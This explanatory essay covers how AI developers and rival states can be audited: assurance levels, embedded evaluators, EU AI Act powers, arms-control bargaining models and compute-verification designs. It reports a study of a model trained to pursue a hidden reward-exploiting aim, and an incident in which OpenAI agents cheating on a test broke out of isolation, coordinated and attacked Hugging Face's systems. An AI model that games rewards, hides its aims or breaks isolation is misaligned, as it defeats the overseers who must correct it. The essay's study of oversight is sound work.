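| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

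They describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It misses abilities that take skill to bring out, and cases where staff do not do what the documents describe, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what staff do. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

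At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads records of release decisions and interviews staff from several departments. This can expose negligence, favourable results picked from a larger set, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. But the auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are therefore much better at finding mistakes than fraud. A company with something to hide will keep it out of the documents and areas it expects the auditor to examine, just as a government building a secret bomb avoids its declared nuclear sites. A good result at these levels is only weak evidence that the company is honest, though if it is honest, the result is evidence that it has been careful.

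AAL-3 is meant to detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, provided the auditor can account for how the company uses its chips. But when the stakes are very high, it would not satisfy someone who believes the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat. AAL-4 is meant for that situation and should reveal even fairly small hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could support agreements between rival states. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

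Like the identity levels described earlier, the AALs are ranks and do not include a detection probability. To measure that probability, somebody would have to plant known problems in a willing company and count how many the auditors found.

### What limited access misses

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on a single model. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained the model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the systems that score answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection probability, and the experiment does not separate the value of the weights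 from that of the data. Still, it is direct evidence that an auditor who can only query a model may miss a serious problem that auditors with more access find.

More access to one model does not help if the problem is elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. The last column below gives a check that could expose each error.

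| Error | Example | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor examines the public model while a riskier one runs inside the company | A complete list of models in use and what each may do |
| Configuration drift | After the audit, the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool | An automatic alert when settings change |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | A model refuses a harmful request, but helps when software splits the task into many steps | A test of the whole system as people use it |
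| Mismatched security | The customer interface is well guarded, but the stored weights are not | An attempted break-in by hired testers |

These checks require the auditor to look at more parts of the company, often in little detail, but not to read the weights or the training data. A one-line entry for every model would do more to prevent portfolio blindness than a month spent examining the weights of the best-known model.

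### Whether more assurance needs more disclosure

On paper it does, since each AAL includes everything the auditor sees at the level below. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to the level sought and to the risk the company seems to pose before the audit. The risk criterion is awkward because outsiders judge a company's risk partly from what it has told them. A company that hides its most dangerous model looks safer and could get a lighter audit.

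They also propose ways to limit what leaves the company. The auditor can work on the company's premises with monitored devices, or run tests in a secure environment, such as the enclave in the pilot described earlier. The secure environment also stops the company from watching the tests and preparing for them. The audit can use a *clean team*, a practice borrowed from company mergers, in which a group may see confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. The company can also divide the audit so that one firm examines security, another examines the model, and neither learns everything.

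However, dividing an audit makes some of the four errors more likely. The firm that examines the model may not know that the weights are poorly secured, and the security firm may not know how dangerous the model would be if stolen. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor combine the findings and take responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor needs to know enough about each part to see how they interact, which brings back some of the disclosure that dividing the audit avoided.

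The possibility of deception is harder to deal with. A list of models takes little effort to produce and reveals little, but the company writes it. An auditor who suspects a false entry needs the right to follow it up anywhere, but doesn't have to use that right everywhere. As with the 1,000 containers earlier, opening about a quarter of the project files at random can be enough to reach a false one. The company has to prepare for the auditor to open any file but discloses only that quarter. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

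More assurance therefore requires authority to inspect more material, but the amount disclosed can grow much less. The difference depends on whether the auditor can draw a random sample. Sampling works for files and test results, but a model's weights are difficult to examine in part.

### From outside tests to an investigation on site

Outside testers have traditionally had access to the model and little else. Since GPT-4, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. Reviewers have also worked from documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public version. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

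In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had no information redacted that was important to its conclusions. A statement like this lets readers know whether they are missing anything important without revealing secrets.

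OpenAI allowed wider access after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

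Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had two days on site and eventually six. If all three investigators had read for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Limited time, as well as limited access, therefore reduced the assurance, and the company could have increased it by giving the investigators more days with the same records.

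The investigation also covered only one incident. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits when companies grant more access, but it is right about the timing, because a test just before release comes too late for anything a model does during development.

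### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have since acted on these promises at different speeds.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see this material and share their evidence and conclusions.

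Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Other professions often judge independence by whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees would probably fall below that threshold. But Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and other work, such as consulting, and a joint business makes those boundaries harder to maintain.

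On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

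| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, during four months on site | OpenAI approves the staff it talks to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
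| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

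Some of OpenAI's restrictions protect secrets while reducing assurance only slightly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is reasonable if attackers could exploit an unrepaired flaw, as long as the published report describes what the assessors found before the repair.

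The limits on talking to staff are harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

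OpenAI could let assessors choose whom to interview in private and keep its right to remove trade secrets from the report. The public would learn no more secrets than under the current terms. The assessors would learn more, but OpenAI could screen them, as it does with Transluce's staff. Employees could also much more easily report problems that their managers would prefer to hide. Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired have since said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

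The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves public readers with portfolio blindness. They will learn only how well OpenAI tests the models it has released, but the July attack involved agents inside the company. The board committee will see the unpublished results, although it is part of OpenAI, the organisation being assessed.

In duration and access, the OpenAI pilots fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Anthropic's arrangement with METR may go further, but even full employee-like access would fall short of AAL-3, because an ordinary employee doesn't have the authority to examine every decision in the company.

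### When the law requires access

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, but the European Commission does not need an invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these do not show whether the developer complies, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The evaluators may use an interface or other technical means, and may ask for source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

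Under the Act, officials must request only data that are strictly necessary and must protect trade secrets and source code. The procedure resembles the staged inspection described earlier. It starts with documents, moves to the model later and includes a penalty for refusal.

Some laws, such as those in Illinois, require companies to be audited, but their effect depends on the level of assurance they require. If a law required only "an audit", a company could comply with three weeks of black-box testing.

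### Choosing a check for two claims

Suppose a developer claims that it correctly reported the results of its 200 safety tests. The auditor wants at least a 90% chance of noticing if ten or more of the results are wrong. The developer first commits to a list of every test and its result. The auditor then draws 41 tests at random and repeats them on the same version of the model, which gives a just over 90% chance of detecting that many errors. Scores vary a little from run to run, so the two sides agree beforehand how large a difference counts as an error.

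Repeating tests will not reveal a bad result that the developer left off the list. The auditor can look for omissions by comparing the list with the log of jobs on the computers that run the tests, which shows when each job ran and how large it was but not what it contained. The auditor also needs evidence that the version under test is the one the developer reported on, such as a matching hash from an enclave. Repeating internal tests is an AAL-2 method, but checking this claim requires only a small part of AAL-2's access. The auditor sees the questions and answers for 41 tests and the job log, and does not need the weights, the training data or meeting minutes.

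The developer's second claim is that it has no undisclosed model in use. Testing the declared models more thoroughly cannot confirm this, and Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed systems among the things that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits miss. A hidden model would still need computing power, so the auditor has to start there. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 99% of their working time over three months. The other 1% equals 1,000 chips running throughout, or about 2.2 million chip-hours. That could be enough to train a small model, but not one at the frontier.

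Using a hidden model takes far less computing power than training it. A team running one on 64 chips would use less than 0.1% of the company's total computing power, and the auditor could not distinguish that use from ordinary gaps in the records. Employees are a better source of evidence. If 30 of the company's 3,000 staff use the model, 60 interviews with people chosen at random have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and about 220 interviews have a 90% chance. Even then, that person has to tell the truth. If the company chooses the 220 people, it can leave out all 30 users. A protected channel for whistleblowers would help, and it discloses nothing until somebody uses it.

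To check this claim, the auditor needs a little information about every chip and freedom to question any employee, but does not need to copy any weights. Even with this access, the claim as worded would be difficult to confirm. Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-3 conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs "exceeding the agreed threshold". Because AAL-3 audits are not yet established as of late 2026, an auditor should decline to certify that no undisclosed model is in use, and offer instead to certify that the records rule out an undisclosed training run above a stated size.

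## Rival states: when inspection reveals too much to be accepted

Between rival states, there may be no check that both gives enough assurance and is acceptable to the inspected state, and the selection procedure described earlier needs at least one. A state may have good reason to refuse inspectors, because its rival could use what they learn to attack it. It can also usually turn them away and arm instead, whereas a company that turns away an auditor may lose customers or break the law.

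Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the *transparency–security trade-off* and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states seldom remove that fear by letting their rivals look everywhere.

### A deal without inspectors

In the model, two states divide something valuable in each of many rounds. State B can invest in arms to get a larger share later. State A can respond with sanctions, war or its own military build-up, all of which are costly. Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share in return. The results are similar if both states can arm.

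Suppose first that A relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What one unit in the next round is worth now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one round of investment succeeds in arming B | 0.1 |
| τ_c | Chance that A detects the investment without inspections | To be found |
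| S | What the two states together lose if they have no deal | 2 |
| k | What one round of investment costs B | 0.1 |
| W | B's total payoff from then on, once armed | 15 |
| V | B's total payoff if A catches it and the deal ends | 5 |

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. B gives up 0.1 units for a 10% chance of gaining 10 units in the next round, which is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.85.

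The left side is what B risks. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance without making itself worse off than it would be with no deal. B loses this reward if the investment succeeds and everyone can see that B has armed (probability λ), or if it fails and A detects the attempt (probability τ_c(1 − λ)). With the example values, the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ_c, so τ_c must be at least 0.39, which means A can miss most attempts in any one round and still deter B.

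The required figure is sensitive to the other values:

| Change to the example | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| B arms twice as fast (λ = 0.2) | 0.93 |
| Arming gains B 6 units instead of 10 | 0.16 |
| Having no deal costs the two states 4 units instead of 2 | 0.14 |

A rule is therefore easier to verify if breaking it brings a smaller advantage. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state that is good at nuclear technology. Limiting it to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few secret weapons would then change the balance of power much less.

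If λ rises above about 0.21 in the example, even guaranteed detection is not enough, because B is too likely to finish arming before A can respond. The model assumes short rounds, which rules this out. For that assumption to hold in practice, inspectors have to find a violation and persuade their government to act before the violation has got far.

### A deal with inspectors

If τ_c is too low, B can admit inspectors and raise the chance of detection to τ_o. But the inspectors may also see where B's forces are weak, which raises M, the total payoff A could expect from a war or an arms race. A deal must now meet two conditions. The first, the *transparency requirement*, has the same form as before, with τ_o in place of τ_c and with S and V adjusted if A would punish B by using what the inspectors saw. The second is the *security requirement*:

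1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is everything the two states can divide, which comes to 20 at one unit a round and a δ of 0.95. The left side adds up what they could get by abandoning the deal. A could exploit its new knowledge in the next round (δM), while B could expel the inspectors and start arming, at a cost of k, with a 10% chance of W and a 90% chance of V. The 1 is the current round's unit, which they have already divided. If the left side exceeds 20, no division can satisfy both states.

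With the example values, M can be at most 14.1. Without inspections, A would get 13 from a conflict (20 minus B's 5 and the 2 that conflict destroys). The deal therefore fails if inspections improve A's position by more than about 1.1 units.

Suppose that A's own intelligence gives a detection probability of 0.2, and that whatever A gains from seeing more, B loses. The range of acceptable inspections then depends on how much military advantage comes with each improvement in detection:

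| A's military gain for each extra 0.1 of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | Any level |
| 0.2 units | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 units | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 unit | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The minimum rises down the table because a stronger A will concede less to B, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating. In the last row, no level of inspection works. At a detection probability of 0.5, both requirements fail because B still has reason to cheat and A already has reason to attack.

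More inspectors cannot make that deal work, but a check that reveals less and is just as likely to detect cheating might. A pass-or-fail measurement like those in the warhead protocols would move the two states towards the top of the table. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave A no military advantage, some level of monitoring would support a deal however strong B's temptation to cheat.

In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman also show that B keeps inspectors out to protect its chances in a conflict, even when everyone already knows it is arming. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state has forbidden weapons.

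### Iraq

The United States drew the opposite conclusion about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, it demanded increasingly intrusive inspections for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Most of the obstructed visits involved the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them. The Office concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime.

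Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no programmes. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did prove it, and at modest cost. But the Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that enough access could settle the question, but doesn't show that Saddam could have granted that access and survived. Washington also may not have accepted a deal that left him in power, especially as he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. There is good evidence that fear of inspectors drove Iraq's behaviour, but the claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off is much more speculative.

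### The interwar years and the Cold War

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production.

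Britain refused such inspections. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know it. The refusal only partly fits the theory, because the British also feared that France, which they had promised to defend, would stop believing the promise. That is a real harm from disclosure, but the model covers a different one, in which the inspecting state uses what it learns against the state it inspects.

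The clearest support comes from US-Soviet negotiations over intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

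In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections of only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides now judged the risk to their secrets small and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

Mikhail Gorbachev also became the Soviet leader in 1985. His wish for an agreement may have made the risk look smaller, so the better inspection method may have been only part of the cause. But the two sides were still arguing about verification after they had settled most other terms, which suggests that the secrets mattered in their own right.

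The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much the trade-off has cost, because nobody knows how much of the spending a deal would have prevented, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, not at random from all failed negotiations.

### Technologies with civilian uses

A ban on a weapon is harder to verify if the weapon resembles something harmless. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) separate two properties of technologies that have both military and civilian uses. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell those uses apart, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see. They examined 24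 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: hardly any agreements |

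Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so only close inspection would reveal its purpose. But by then satellites also served ordinary military forces and commercial customers, and a 1984 American report to Congress concluded that inspections could disclose too much about both uses. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

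The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. But the dead zone contains just five cases, and the same researchers proposed the theory and rated the technologies "high" or "low" on each property.

Nuclear technology gives more reason for hope. Its civilian and military uses are very hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make bomb material. States still accepted intrusive inspections, because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

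The two papers explain differently why the SALT I talks produced limits in the early 1970s after a proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but that missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch pads. By the 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos and looked different from space rockets. Both changes probably helped. The clearer difference between missiles and space rockets is useful to negotiators because states can create such differences deliberately, by agreeing to keep permitted activities at places or in forms that inspectors can recognise.

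Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control military AI will face insurmountable problems. Inspectors would need to see inside an AI system to learn its purpose, and that access might reveal secrets about many weapons and products. They instead recommend agreements about behaviour, which outsiders can verify from its effects, but only after the harm has occurred.

But AI is not one of their 24 technologies. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, so the prediction is an extrapolation. It also assumes that inspectors must find out what an AI system is for. An agreement could instead limit something easier to recognise, such as the computing power used to train a model.

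Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones. Their civilian economies would then have had to do without motor vehicles. A limit on large training runs sacrifices much less, but it too restricts harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

### What inspectors would have to establish about AI

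*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been through peer review, applies this approach to computing. It covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for, and inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

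1. Did the declared work really produce the declared models and outputs?
2. Do those models, data and code comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also do work that nobody declared?
4. Does the state have other large data centres that it has not declared?

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the route inspectors watch least closely, as with undeclared nuclear facilities, so the agreement can give no more assurance than the inspectors' check on that route.

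The RAND team proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Code, data and model weights, unless a sealed system analyses the records | Some versions exist but are probably breakable |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Weights and users' data in transit | Needs development, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
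| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | When and how hard the chips work, plus the code and data for any work that inspectors repeat | Needs development, and leaves a wide margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations privately | Whatever employees know, unless the rules limit the subject | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | The same | Could start soon |
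| National intelligence | Each state uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Anything, because the inspected state sets no limits | In use already |

Chip features would give the most precise answers, but rival states would have to trust the same kind of hardware that the enclaves described earlier use. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. A software update might not repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

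Taps and sensors avoid this problem because technicians can attach them to existing chips, and both states can examine the devices first. The computers that analyse the readings could sit in a building that both states guard. The inspecting state would supply the computers and make sure nobody tampered with them. The inspected state would control every cable and person leaving the building, so that only a short result got out. But keeping the margin of error small might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. A secret project that used only a small share of a state's computing power could still hide within that margin.

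The last three layers need no new technology and rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Teams could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering, and a government could choose a few loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely.

That possibility also weakens the claim that the six layers are largely independent. If each layer caught half of all violations and the layers failed independently, a violator would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies together. If the three personnel layers always failed together, and the three technical layers did too, but the two groups failed independently of each other, the violator would escape 25% of the time. The real rate is probably between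 these two, because tampering with a technical layer also takes people, any of whom might talk.

### A design for states that do not trust each other's chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, chooses one system instead of listing many. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The draft assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all its companies, one side to cheat and the other to steal secrets. Inspection would proceed as follows:

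1. Network taps record the data moving between the chips in a data centre.
2. The taps send the inspecting state a signed hash of each record, which works as a commitment. The records themselves stay with the inspected state.
3. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The inspected state feeds the matching records into computers that have no outside connection. Several computers of different origin repeat the work and compare results, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other.
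5. The computers release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand, and the operators wipe their memory.

The system also depends on guards, cameras, and sensors for stray radio or sound signals, because nobody can yet guarantee that a sealed device will reveal tampering by a capable state. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months of a decision.

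That timetable is hard to reconcile with the RAND paper. Cankaya expects ordinary components to be enough in principle. The RAND team warns that tapping all the traffic between chips would mean modifying proprietary equipment, some of which comes in the same package as the chips. Taps further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less traffic. Engineers could settle much of this disagreement by testing both placements in one data centre.

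Cankaya aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. A state that signs an agreement and cheats wants to stay hidden, and inspectors need to catch it only once to expose it. The approach relies on the deterrence condition given earlier, which assumes that a violator minds being caught.

False alarms are a more serious difficulty, which the draft acknowledges. A hash may fail to match because a state cheated, but also because a cosmic ray altered one bit in a chip's memory or the checking software had an error. Cankaya expects millions of workloads to be screened each day. If inspectors checked a million a day and one honest workload in ten million failed to match, they would have about 37 false alarms a year.

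The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they got used to dismissing mismatches as faults, a state could cheat and blame a fault. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest false-alarm rate leaves the model's results intact, but a higher one makes a deal harder to sustain because even a compliant state may be punished.

Cankaya proposes extensive testing to learn what usually causes false alarms, followed by an agreed series of increasingly revealing investigations, like the staged inspection described earlier. The series must end by attributing the alarm to either a fault or a party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests first requesting an explanation, then investigating more closely, and finally shutting down the data centre temporarily. But some faults may never have a clear explanation, and the draft does not settle what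 procedure both sides would accept.

### Whether imperfect monitoring would be enough

The model helps separate two disputes about AI, one over how much detection a deal needs and the other over how much an inspector would learn in achieving that detection.

On the first, the pessimists have a strong argument if a secret AI project could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Both λ and W would be large, and the required detection probability could approach or exceed 1. The model also assumes that everyone learns at once when B succeeds in arming, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A state with a powerful secret model might prefer to use it quietly for research or hacking, which would make cheating harder to deter than the formula implies. If a secret project would bring only a modest lead or take many months, a detection probability well below 1 could be enough.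 Nobody can yet measure these quantities reliably.

On the second dispute, the pessimists' case is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe assume that better detection means showing inspectors more of an AI system. Commitments, random samples and jointly guarded computers are meant to let inspectors detect violations reliably while learning little else, as the missile sensor did for the INF Treaty. But so far they are mostly designs, and the RAND team expects the technical layers to remain open to evasion until much more research is done.

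How much an inspection must reveal also depends on the rule being checked. Checking a limit on very large training runs requires a rough account of computing power and a search for hidden data centres. The hardest violation to detect in Cankaya's draft is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A machine would have to examine what the model reads and writes, which comes much closer to the dead zone. An agreement that began with large training runs would therefore require less of inspectors and reveal less to them.

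Even this limit would become harder to verify over time. As chips and methods improve, a training run that now needs thousands of chips will need fewer, and smaller clusters are easier to hide. The RAND team therefore expects verification only to delay the spread of a given ability, leaving time to understand new systems and prepare defences.

Both AI designs are intended mainly for use between the United States and China. According to the RAND paper, by early 2025 lawmakers in both countries appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind, a fear that reliable verification could reduce. In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe judged that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up militarily. Verification cannot remove that objection, because a state that expects to gain by waiting has reason to refuse even an inspection that reveals nothing.

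The two governments would also have to decide who does the checking. Each would probably admit a third party more readily than the other's officials, although the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows that neutral status alone does not protect secrets. An outside body would also lack the intelligence services most likely to find a hidden data centre. AAL-4 includes continuous audits, which their designers suggested for agreements like this, but it does not specify who should conduct them.

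The two states could test this system before signing a treaty. They could install taps and a jointly guarded computer in one data centre that runs only public models, and each could then try to cheat. The trial would expose no valuable weights, and it would show how often the equipment misses violations and how often it flags an honest operator by mistake.
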